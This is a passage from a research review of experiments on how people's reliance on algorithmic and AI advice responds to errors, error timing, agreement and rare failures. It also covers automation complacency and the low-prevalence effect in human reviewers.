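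Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, measured how people used the next piece of advice. Their participants managed flood protection and forecast a river's level in each of ten rounds, losing tokens for every centimetre of error. They made a forecast, saw the adviser's, revised their own and then learned the true level. Both groups received the same advice, but one believed it came from an algorithm and the other believed it came from a human expert. The advice was so wrong in the first round that participants who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens, but it was good in the other nine rounds.

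After the bad advice, the weight of advice changed by almost the same amount in the two groups, with a difference of 0.007. This is weak evidence that the source of the advice makes no difference, because only 87 people remained after exclusions and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.26 to 0.28, which is very wide compared with the average weight of 0.36. Participants could also see the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they had reason to treat the bad forecast as unusual.

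People probably judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than a person's. It is less clear whether they also reduce their reliance on the algorithm more sharply, and this may depend on how much else they know about its record.

### How quickly reliance recovers

The flood experiment also measured how reliance changed over the nine good rounds. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight of advice rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the human expert, or by 0.32 after adjusting for participants' initial expectations. Only the adjusted figure is significant at the 5% level, and its confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.6.

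If the result holds up, one bad forecast does not permanently reduce people's reliance on an algorithm that then performs well. But Leffrang and colleagues had no group that received good advice throughout, so some of the rise in reliance might have happened even without the miss. The miss also came before any hits, and people may respond differently to a miss that follows a long run of hits.

Gill and colleagues observed reactions round by round, using the game of rock-paper-scissors. In their main analysis, 88 people played 50 rounds against a human opponent with help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. The player chose a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation and then kept the first choice or switched. The table gives the share of players who rejected the algorithm's advice in the following round, counting only advice that contradicted their first choice:

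| Result of the round | After following the advice | After rejecting the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 15.5% | 79.0% |
| Draw | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| Loss | 37.1% | 58.0% |

Among players who had followed the advice, a win lowered the next rejection rate by 12 points relative to a draw, and a loss raised it by about 10, so misses did not appear to count for more than hits. Players were less even-handed about their own judgment. Those who had rejected the advice rejected it again at the same rate after a win as after a draw, but less often after a loss.

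Players may have reacted too strongly to the latest result. Following the algorithm every time would have raised the chance of winning a round only from 30.8% to 35.2%, so a single win or loss was very weak evidence of the algorithm's quality. A Bayesian player would barely have changed how much they relied on it after one round.

Players who received more winning recommendations in the first five rounds tended to reject less advice later (a correlation of −0.29). The number of losing recommendations became a significant predictor only when Gill and colleagues counted over the first 15 rounds or more. Even so, reliance did not grow over the game as a whole. Players rejected 49.0% of contradicting advice in the first 25 rounds and 51.3% in the last 25. The gap between players who relied on the algorithm more and those who relied on it less widened as the game went on, although all of them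 could see how the advice had turned out.

### Updating compared with a Bayesian benchmark

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tried to work out how much each participant should have changed their mind, which the experiments above do not establish. In their study, 240 US adults used a simulated AI assistant for three tasks of ten trials each. The assistant was right 30% of the time at detecting grammatical errors, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about images. On each trial, the participant either answered alone or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

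The benchmark is the Beta model, with a starting belief that can differ from person to person. After each outcome, the expected accuracy should change by

change = (outcome − expected accuracy) / (strength of starting belief + outcomes seen so far)

Here the outcome is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and the outcomes seen so far include the latest one. The strength of the starting belief is the number of imaginary past outcomes it counts as. To estimate it, the researchers asked participants before each task how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who expects 70% accuracy, and would revise that to about 73% after a hit or 64% after a miss, is treating the starting belief as worth ten outcomes.

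Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but by only about half as much as the benchmark required. The person in the example would go down to about 67% after a miss instead of 64%, and up to a little over 71% after a hit instead of 73%. Since the benchmark is based on people's predictions of how they would react, the result also suggests they reacted less than they expected. This underreaction is nearly the opposite of the popular picture of algorithm aversion, in which one visible error destroys confidence.

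Beliefs about the AI also carried over between tasks. Each extra ten points in a participant's rating of the AI at the end of one task went with a rating three to four points higher at the start of the next, even though the AI's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. A reviewer who has watched an AI summarise documents well might therefore expect its code to be good before seeing any evidence that it is. This carryover matters because Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs were the main predictor of whether people let the AI answer.

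An average of half the proper revision could mean that everyone adjusts a little too weakly, or that people often don't adjust at all. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same three researchers reanalysed the data to distinguish between these explanations. Participants left their estimates unchanged in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. Revisions were 0.49 times as large as the benchmark's across all trials, but 0.95 times as large in the trials where the estimate changed. Much of the apparent under-adjustment therefore comes from trials in which participants made no revision.

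The figure of 0.95 covers only trials with a visible change, which leaves out the weakest responses, so it doesn't mean that people are good Bayesians whenever they pay attention. An unchanged estimate may also hide a small change in belief. Suppose someone gives the AI a 90% chance of being right, and their starting belief carries as much weight as ten outcomes. On the fifth outcome, a hit should raise the estimate by only 0.7 points, which a person using a 100-point slider might not bother to enter, whereas a miss should lower it by six. The data partly fit this reading, since estimates were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the participant expected.

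Rounding can't be the whole explanation, however. Some participants never changed their estimate within any task, even though their initial estimates were off by about 30 points on average, much like everyone else's. By the end of a task they were still off by about 30, while the other participants had reduced their error to 21.

The reanalysis also compared 18 rules for how a person's estimates might develop over a task. The rule that estimates never change fitted best in 35.5% of cases. Among the rules that allow change, the most frequent best fit was one in which people respond differently to the AI's successes and failures. However, ten trials are too few to make these classifications very reliable. When Biswas and colleagues simulated data from the latter rule, their method identified it correctly only 40% of the time.

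### Why reliance could still drift upward

If a miss costs an adviser more than a hit gains, reliance might seem bound to fall. It isn't, because hits can be far more numerous. Suppose each hit raises the weight of advice by a fixed amount and each miss lowers it by a larger one. Reliance then rises on average when

share of misses < gain per hit / (gain per hit + loss per miss)

If a miss lowers reliance five times as much as a hit raises it, reliance rises as long as the AI is wrong less than one time in six. For an AI that is wrong once in 100 items, a miss would have to lower reliance 99 times as much as a hit raises it to keep reliance level.

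A reviewer's trust in an AI can grow even if she reacts more strongly to misses than to hits, because misses are rare. She need not be making an error. The reviewer who had seen 20 hits would lower her estimate of the AI's accuracy 21 times as much after a miss as she would raise it after another hit. If the AI is exactly as accurate as she expects, these changes cancel out over time. If it is right 99% of the time, misses come less often than she expects, so her estimate rises. Updating at half the proper rate would slow the rise but not reverse it.

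The experiments fit this account loosely. Dietvorst and colleagues' model missed about four times in five under the bonus rule, and people who had seen it perform were less willing to use it. The rock-paper-scissors algorithm was only slightly useful, and reliance on it stayed level. In the flood experiment, where nine forecasts out of ten were good, the weight people gave the algorithm recovered. The tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the account.

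**Some misses go unseen.** In the flood, rock-paper-scissors and AI-assistant experiments, participants learned after every round how good the advice had been, whether or not they had checked it. A reviewer at work often doesn't find out, and she will probably count a miss she doesn't notice as a hit. Suppose each miss lowers her reliance 20 times as much as a hit raises it, and the AI is wrong five times in 100. If she sees every miss, she will rely on the AI slightly less over time, because the five misses outweigh the 95 hits. If she notices only one of the five, she counts 99 hits and one miss, and her reliance rises sharply. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms when errors go unseen or predictions are nearly perfect.

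A reviewer may not count a miss against the AI, perhaps because the case was hard and she would have got it wrong too. Gill and colleagues' players behaved somewhat like this. After they followed the algorithm and lost, they were significantly more likely to reject its next recommendation if their own first choice would have won. If their own choice would only have drawn, the increase was not significant.

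Familiarity might also make people more forgiving, but the evidence is thin. Tariq and colleagues told some readers that algorithms had handled admissions for the past ten years and were the standard method. This narrowed the gap between readers' ratings of human and algorithmic errors, mostly because they judged the human's error more severely (4.60 instead of 4.23). Their rating of the algorithm's error hardly changed (4.91 instead of 5.01). The framing had a stronger effect on which decision-maker readers recommended for future use. People might therefore keep using an established AI even after an error they consider serious.

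These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different responses to better information. If misses are rare, a reviewer who learns about every one will still rely more on an accurate AI, and rightly so, though her reliance will dip after each miss. If misses have gone unseen, telling her about them should reduce her reliance. If she excuses the misses she already knows about, a fuller list may change very little.

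## Experiments on early versus late errors, and on learning without feedback

An AI that starts well soon has a good record, so people who come to rely on it may be responding to how often it has been right rather than when. To test whether early success matters in itself, researchers have to keep the number of correct answers the same and change only their timing. A rational reviewer would either ignore the order or give more weight to recent results, so giving extra weight to the first few would suggest a bias.

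### The same hits in a different order

*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) reports the cleanest test of this. The researchers showed 900 people online 24 records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. They told one group that the records came from AI models predicting share prices, another that they came from human forecasters, and a third that they came from dice rolls. Each record also appeared in reverse, so someone who saw four successes at the start of one record saw the same four at the end of another.

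The number of successes had a large effect. People in the AI group relied on the next prediction a little over 20% of the time when most of the eight earlier predictions had failed, and about 80% of the time when most had succeeded. But moving the successes from the first half of the record to the second changed people's answers by close to zero on average, for both the AI and the human forecasters.

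A regression did find that late successes made people in the AI group less likely to count on another success, by at most about five percentage points. For dice, the drop was about 14 points. This looks like the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely, so it is poor evidence that people stuck to their first impressions.

The design is tidy, but it omits much of a reviewer's experience. People saw each record all at once, and each record could describe a different forecaster, so nobody could get used to one AI and then be disappointed by it.

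### First impressions of a system in use

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) describes an experiment in which people saw 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, one at a time, each labeled by a simulated classifier. The classifier got 19 right. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little about it. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

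The order affected only the people with training. Those who saw the correct labels first gave higher trust ratings on average, but their trust fell as the errors arrived. Afterwards, 21 of the 28 described this fall. Among those who saw the errors first, trust started low and mostly stayed low, although the last 19 labels were all correct. Only eight of these 27 said their trust had risen. One noticed the improvement but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous". Novices overestimated the system's accuracy in either order, probably because they couldn't recognise the errors.

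Early outcomes therefore seem to have counted more for trained users in this task. But part of the difference in average trust would appear even in someone with no bias. If a person's trust always equaled the share of labels that had been right so far, it would average about 80% over the eight ratings with the correct labels first and 17% with the errors first. It would end at 47.5% in both cases.

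Measures taken at the end avoid this problem, but their results were mixed. The trained users' final estimates of the system's accuracy still depended on the order, while a final trust questionnaire showed no significant effect of order (p = 0.055). The most convincing sign of a first impression is that trust hardly recovered after a bad start, which is evidence that early failure does lasting damage. The results give much less support to the idea that early success protects trust in an AI later, since the people who saw the correct labels first did lower their trust.

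In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) had 201 participants complete three sessions in a week, with two house searches in each. In each search, participants had to find the one house among 12 listings that met a set of requirements, and could ask a system for a suggestion. The system's two suggestions in a session were either both right or both wrong. Eight groups covered every order of sessions with right and wrong suggestions, and participants rated their trust in the system after each session.

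One good session raised average trust more when it came first than when it came last. With two good sessions, the order made no significant difference. The table first gives the average trust that two simple rules would produce. It then shows how often people who opened the system's suggestion in the last session submitted it as their answer.

| Order of sessions | Average if trust equals the share of good sessions so far | Average if trust depends only on the latest session | Suggestions submitted in the last session (first search, second search) |
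|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, bad | 61% | 33% | 7%, 21% |
| Bad, good, bad | 28% | 33% | 6%, 6% |
| Bad, bad, good | 11% | 33% | 67%, 73% |
| Good, good, bad | 89% | 67% | 11%, 11% |
| Good, bad, good | 72% | 67% | 71%, 93% |
| Bad, good, good | 39% | 67% | 53%, 72% |

A person who simply kept count would show the apparent first-impression effect with one good session (61% against 11%). With two good sessions, the gap would be just as large (89% against 39%), but Tolmeijer and colleagues did not find such a gap. Their null result fits better with people judging the system mainly by its latest session, although with groups of about 25, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

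How people used the suggestions also depended on recent quality. After two good sessions, those who opened a wrong suggestion submitted it only 11% of the time. They could check it against the requirements by viewing the listing, which is much easier than most reviewing. History had more effect on whether people asked for suggestions at all. In the group that never received a good suggestion, the share who opened one fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. People who stop asking can't discover that a system has improved, which may be one reason a bad start is harder to undo than a good one.

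### Why studies find opposite effects

Some results point the other way. In a student experiment presented through the Berlin University Alliance, participants rated an AI as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, but the weight they gave its advice did not differ significantly. By contrast, Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports that early errors reduce trust in an AI more than later ones do, even if the AI performs accurately afterwards. Neither source is strong evidence, since the first is a student abstract and the second is a summary of a research project.

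Slow recovery of trust after an error could explain both results. In a trivia experiment, the US national laboratory PNNL (2025) found that trust in a language model dropped immediately after an error and recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of how reliable its answers were. An early error would then lower more of the trust ratings in a session, so it would look worse when researchers average them. A late error would leave less time for recovery, so it would look worse when researchers ask only at the end. An order effect in trust ratings is therefore hard to interpret unless we know when people gave them.

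### Confirmation bias about advisers

People could keep an early impression of an adviser if they discounted later results that contradicted it. Leong and Zaki (2017), in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, looked for this confirmation bias by having 26 people bet for or against the predictions of three supposed financial advisers, who were right 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. Participants placed each bet before seeing the prediction, then learned whether it was correct. After 36 rounds with each adviser, they had bet on the best one 84% of the time, the worst 23% of the time, and the middle one 67% of the time, although that adviser was no better than a coin toss.

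To explain that optimism, Leong and Zaki compared two models of learning. Both allow people to begin with a favourable opinion. In the first, people update as a Bayesian would. In the second, they treat a surprising result as though it had partly gone the way they expected, with

discount on a surprising result = distance between expected accuracy and 50%

Someone who expects 80% accuracy counts a miss as 70% a miss and 30% a hit. Someone who expects 50% accuracy counts every hit and miss in full, and someone who expects 20% counts a hit as 70% a hit and 30% a miss.

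Order matters greatly under this rule. In a simplified version that starts from the Beta(1,1) belief and, unlike the original, assumes accuracy is constant, expected accuracy ends at about 77% after five hits followed by five misses, and at about 23% after the reverse order. An unbiased learner would end at 50% in both cases.

The biased model fitted 19 of the 26 participants better than the unbiased model did, but its advantage was modest. On average, it assigned a probability of 0.65 to the bet a person made, compared with 0.62 for the unbiased model. Despite their favourable expectations, people recognised fairly quickly that the worst adviser was poor.

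A second experiment changed the first impression directly. Before they began betting, thirty people saw star ratings, which they took to reflect the advisers' past performance. Two advisers were each right half the time, but one had three stars and the other had two. Over 28 rounds with each, people bet on the three-star adviser 76% of the time and on the two-star adviser 42% of the time. So a reputation can survive a good deal of contrary feedback. But this reputation came from a label on a human adviser, and it is uncertain whether early successes by an AI would have the same effect.

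When Leong and Zaki showed one group's ratings of the advisers to a second group, the second group picked up the first group's optimism and exaggerated it. A new reviewer who asks colleagues how good an AI is might therefore start with too high an opinion of it, even if every colleague has watched it fail.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

The participants in that study learned the truth after every bet, and the house hunters could check a suggestion. A reviewer of AI work often can do neither. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied how people judge advisers without such feedback. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, chose the fuller one and said how sure they were. They then heard a virtual adviser's opinion in a recorded human voice and answered again. The researchers adjusted the difficulty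 so that first answers would be right about 70% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback.

Even without feedback, a person can notice how often an adviser agrees with her. If their errors are independent and there are only two possible answers,

agreement rate = own accuracy × adviser's accuracy + (1 − own accuracy) × (1 − adviser's accuracy)

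A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of items and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%, so agreement is a weak but usable signal of an adviser's accuracy. In the first experiment, where advisers' errors were independent of the participants', people without feedback let the more accurate advisers influence them more. Neither trust nor influence changed significantly over the 500 trials.

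She can also consider her own confidence. If she is 80% sure of her answer and the adviser disagrees, she should give the adviser a 20% chance of being right. If she is 55% sure, that chance is 45%, and the disagreement tells her little about the adviser. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use this rule, which they call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. With it, she can detect that an adviser is better than she is, which she couldn't do by simply counting agreements.

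Problems arise when the errors are not independent. A second experiment, with 46 people, separately varied advisers' accuracy and how often they agreed with participants, setting each at about 80% or 60%. Without feedback, people's trust ratings rose with agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. Accuracy still had a small effect on how far advice moved their answers, so they had apparently picked up something about it that they didn't report. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect on trust, but people still preferred the advisers who agreed with them more often.

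A third experiment tested the role of confidence. All three advisers were right about 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one agreed more when participants were confident, another agreed more when they were unsure, and the third's agreement didn't depend on confidence. Participants most trusted the adviser who agreed more when they were confident if they received no feedback, but trusted that adviser least if they did. The support for the heuristic is incomplete, though, because without feedback, participants clearly trusted that adviser more than the one whose agreement didn't depend on confidence, but the difference from the one who agreed more when they were unsure could have been due to chance.

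### An AI with the reviewer's blind spots

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 code changes as sound or faulty before she sees an AI's verdict on each. She gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and never learns which. The table compares two AIs she might work with, using the proportions that Pescetelli and Yeung gave two of their advisers.

| | AI that shares her blind spots | AI with different blind spots |
|---|---|---|
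| Agrees with her on the 70 she gets right | 55 | 55 |
| Agrees with her on the 30 she gets wrong | 25 | 5 |
| Total agreement | 80 | 60 |
| AI's correct verdicts | 60 | 80 |

If she judges by agreement, she will think the first AI is 80% accurate and the second 60%, when the reverse is true. The two AIs agree with her equally often when she is right, so the first AI's 20 extra agreements all come from changes that both it and she get wrong.

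Weighting by her confidence would shrink this lead but couldn't reverse it. The AIs differ only on the items she gets wrong, and an AI earns credit for agreeing with her wrong answers as long as she is more than 50% sure of them. The lead is small if she is hesitant about those answers, so blind spots do the most harm when she doesn't suspect them.

Her preference for the first AI also leads her to misuse both AIs. When the second AI disagrees with her, it is right in 25 of 40 cases, so switching to its verdict every time would raise her accuracy from 70% to 80%. The first AI is right in only five of its 20 disagreements with her, and switching to its verdict every time would lower her accuracy to 60%. Its agreement doesn't help her either, because she is right on 69% of the 80 changes where they agree, no more often than when she works alone. People still tend to become more confident in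 an answer when an adviser shares it.

### Agreement with a machine-learning model

The advisers in the dots experiments sounded like people, but Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people also use agreement to judge a model. Their participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a date again, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. The first 20 cases were ones where people in a pilot study had felt confident and had mostly agreed with each other. Depending on the group, the model's prediction matched the majority answer in 40%, 70% or all of these cases. Participants never learned whether their own predictions or the model's were correct.

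The level of agreement in those 20 cases significantly affected how willing participants were to follow the model in the next ten. The 20 cases included some that most people got wrong, so a confident answer was not always correct. Lu and Yin warn that people may therefore rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that would complement them.

In a second experiment, participants saw the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before continuing. Their reliance then depended mostly on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect. In the dots experiment, by contrast, people favoured advisers who agreed with them even when they got feedback on every trial. A single accuracy score may be easier to use than hundreds of separate results that people have to remember and combine. Such a score would show the reviewer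 in the code example which AI is weaker, but not which kinds of change it gets wrong.

In a third experiment, the effect of confident disagreement also depended on when the model usually agreed with people. It reduced reliance on a model that agreed mostly when they were sure, but made no difference for one that agreed mostly when they were unsure. A reviewer may therefore rely just as much on an AI after it contradicts her if it has mainly supported her on hard cases.

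### How strong the case is for a lasting effect of early success

When people can recognise errors, there is only weak evidence that early success itself has a lasting effect. The rock-paper-scissors study found a modest correlation between early wins and later reliance, but the researchers did not control when the wins came. Experiments that controlled the timing found either little effect on later behaviour or an effect on ratings that partly reflects how the ratings were averaged. The evidence that early failure does lasting harm is somewhat stronger, at least for experts.

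These experiments are also a limited guide to how people review a reliable AI. The insect classifier was wrong more often than right, and the longest run of correct answers in any of the order experiments was 19. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct answers before the first error might react quite differently.

When people can't recognise errors, it matters much less whether the errors come early or late. The novices who looked at insect photographs probably had trouble telling wrong labels from right ones, and changing the order made no detectable difference to their trust. In the code example, the 25 shared errors would count in the AI's favour whether they came first or last. A reviewer who can't recognise errors can rely on the AI too much even without a bias towards early success.

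## Experiments on detecting failures after long reliable performance

In most advice experiments that gave feedback, participants learned the right answer whether or not they had noticed the adviser's mistake, so they only had to decide how much the mistake should count. Monitoring experiments study an earlier step, in which a person has to notice an automated system's occasional failures, often while doing something else.

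Experiments on failure detection measure how often people catch failures, how often they raise false alarms and how long they look, instead of the weight of advice. A low catch rate alone doesn't prove that reliable performance has made anyone careless. To show that, a study has to compare the same people early and late, or people whose systems had different records of reliability. Only some of the studies cited as evidence of complacency make either comparison.

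### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They had to spot any malfunctions the routine missed. The share the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

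After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one with alternating reliability. The average detection rates usually quoted from the experiment are 33% for constant reliability and 82% for alternating reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the type of reliability made no difference.

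The gap took time to develop, so this is evidence of change over time, at least within a session. But constant reliability is not the same as a long run of success. Some people in the constant condition had a routine that missed malfunctions at a steady, high rate. They had plenty of failures to notice, but no sign that the system's performance could change.

The alternating group got a sign every ten minutes that the automation could change. Under the checking rule, a reviewer who thinks the AI may change has good reason to keep checking. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from sensible vigilance in the alternating group rather than carelessness in the other. That vigilance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the sampling model showed that monitoring was inefficient under constant, highly reliable automation.

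### Attention and expertise

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the later experiments and attributed complacency to how people divide their attention. People pay more attention to manual tasks, which don't get done unless they act, than to tasks a machine is already handling. Each period without trouble makes it seem safer to pay less attention to the automated task, but people attend to it more again after they notice a failure. They can also look directly at a display that shows a failure and not take it in, so a record of where they looked may overstate how much they checked.

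This account explains why the effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. It also means that people can become complacent because another task is more pressing, even if they have no false beliefs about the automation.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Practice with a reliable system consists mostly of stretches in which nothing goes wrong, so there is no obvious reason why it should help. (Deliberately showing people failures during training is a different remedy.)

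The evidence on physicians supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews studies, including one of physicians trained in AI literacy, in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when an AI's suggestion was wrong. He warns that these studies were small or had design limits, and that they do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Comparing cases with right and wrong advice also measures only how much the doctors over-relied on the system, not whether they were more sceptical when they first used it.

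A programmer who approves an agent's commands between pieces of her own work is much like the participants who had several tasks. Someone who reviews AI output full time is closer to those who only monitored. Research on searching for rare objects gives some reason to worry that full-time reviewers will miss failures too, although the flight experiment might suggest they won't.

### Rare targets

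In a visual search experiment, people look for a target among other objects and say whether it is there. The experiment doesn't have to involve automation or a second task. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often the target appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

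*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* finds that radiologists, like non-experts, miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms as targets become rarer. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in airport screeners, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

When someone reviews AI work, the targets are the AI's errors. If the effect carries over, the reviewer will catch a smaller share of them as the AI improves, even if she never forms an opinion about the AI. The final work may still improve. Applied to 1,000 items, the figures from 2005 imply that 35 errors would get through when half the items are faulty, 16 when a tenth are, and three when one in a hundred is. The lower catch rate therefore offsets only part of the benefit of a better AI.

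How often each kind of target appears may also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Unfamiliarity with the rare items could explain some of the difference. Still, if a code reviewer regularly finds small errors, her overall record may overstate how alert she is to a kind of security hole that turns up once a year.

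All these studies compare levels of performance at different frequencies. They don't show what happens to one person as errors gradually become rarer.

### A higher threshold or a weaker eye

People can miss more errors for two quite different reasons. They may demand more evidence before they call something an error, or they may have become worse at telling errors from sound work. Signal detection theory separates the two by taking false alarms into account. It measures the ability to tell errors from sound work as

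d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that the reviewer rejects.

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 items, ten of which contain errors. The table shows her starting performance and two ways her catch rate could fall to 50%.

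| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Errors missed | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 1.6 | 157 |
| With a higher threshold | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| With a weaker ability to tell errors apart | 50% | 16% | 1 | 5 | 157 |

When this reviewer raises her threshold, she misses about 3.4 more errors but makes about 135 fewer wrongful rejections. This reduces total harm unless a missed error does more than about 39 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. If she instead lost the ability to tell errors from correct advice, she would miss more errors without that reduction in wrongful rejections. An observer could not tell from her catch rate alone which change had happened.

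In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that when targets are rare, people have a higher threshold for reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items (d′) stays the same. In one experiment, the frequency of targets rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. As targets became more common, people's thresholds fell and they searched longer before answering that there was no target. As targets became rarer, both changes reversed. d′ did not change throughout. This is good evidence that people's thresholds and search times shift over time, and that the effects of rarity reverse when targets become common again.

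Wolfe and Van Wert treat how long people search before giving up as separate from their threshold for deciding that they have found a target, and hold that prevalence affects both. A reviewer who stops reading a long code change after the first screen may be able to recognise the bug on the fourth. As errors become rarer, she may both stop sooner and need more evidence before she flags something.

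A simpler explanation is that people get used to answering "no target" and press the key too soon. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many of the missed targets in their task came from hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. Haste can't be the whole explanation, because when Wolfe and Van Wert put a target in 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search, people raised more false alarms but did not give the common "target" answer any faster. Instead, they became much slower to declare a bag clear.

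If reviewers miss errors because of the threshold and early stopping, making errors more common should help. This is one reason researchers have tried adding known errors to the queue.

### Wandering minds

Eye-tracking studies complicate the idea that ability stays the same. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which people often never looked at the rare targets they missed. When they did look at one, they were more likely to dismiss it than if such targets had been common.

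Dewis and colleagues suspected that people's minds were wandering. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of trials for one group and on 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, participants answered an on-screen question about whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

People missed more targets when their minds were wandering, and this increase was larger in the group with rare targets. Once the statistical models accounted for mind wandering, adding target frequency often did little to improve their predictions. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity probably also has some direct influence.

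Two details support that caution. First, mind wandering can't explain why the group with rare targets was generally quicker to say that no target was there, because people whose minds were wandering took longer to give that answer. Second, the group with rare targets reported more mind wandering after trials with a target, but not clearly more after trials without one. If rare targets made minds wander in general, the difference should have appeared on both kinds of trial, because nobody knows before searching whether a target is present.

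The study compares how much people's minds wandered in two groups, but does not report whether they wandered more as the session went on. For reviewers, it mainly suggests that a missed error can have more than one cause. A reviewer who has raised her threshold for flagging errors can lower it if she is told that errors are more common than she thinks, but that information may not help much if her mind is on something else.

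### How feedback changes the effect

People don't always become more reluctant to report a target when it is rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people saw dots ranging from purple to blue and judged whether each was blue. The main analysis covers 51 people, who each judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In each set, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range, but only a tenth of the remaining 400 did. Nobody told the participants about this change.

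People became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue when they received feedback, and more willing when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed largely the same in both conditions. The experiment compares the same people before and after the drop, so it shows a change over time and not just a difference between groups.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people notice. When targets are rare, most chances to make a mistake involve non-targets, so someone who gets feedback learns that she is raising too many false alarms and becomes stricter about answering "blue". Someone without feedback notices only that she keeps answering "not blue", so she may suspect that she is missing something and start answering "blue" more often.

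Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar split in visual search. The target appeared on 80% of trials in some blocks and on 20% in others. When targets were rare, the 106 people who received feedback missed a larger share of them and stopped searching sooner on trials without a target. The 98 who received no feedback showed neither effect reliably, but they raised more false alarms.

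Dewis and colleagues also gave no feedback, but their participants did miss more of the rare targets. The results may differ because their targets were rarer than Cox's and each person saw only one frequency throughout a long session. It is therefore unclear whether reviewers who seldom learn if they were right would object to more things that are fine as the AI improves, or miss more of its errors.

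The effects of feedback can also outlast it. Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes. People who did the feedback condition first did not become more willing to report rare targets when the feedback stopped. They seemed to keep the strict threshold for reporting that they had learned. A reviewer who learns the job with regular feedback on a good AI could keep a strict threshold through months of work without feedback.

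### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The search experiments vary how often there is something to find, but their participants work without AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when an AI gives them better help. He began with a formal model in which a better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive. In this model, if effort falls far enough, a person with the better AI does worse than a person with a weaker one.

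Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI gets 20% of cases wrong and the reviewer catches half of those errors, so 10% of cases end up wrong. If a better AI gets 12% wrong, the combined result is worse only if the reviewer now catches fewer than one error in six. In this example, fewer errors would get through with the better AI even after a moderate decline in checking.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. He gave a random subset of the recruiters an AI's recommendations, and he also randomly varied the quality of those recommendations. As Collins (2024) explains in *Human-AI collaboration*, the recruiters had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, and the data came from an international test of adult skills. The experiment therefore had correct answers that the résumés did not state directly.

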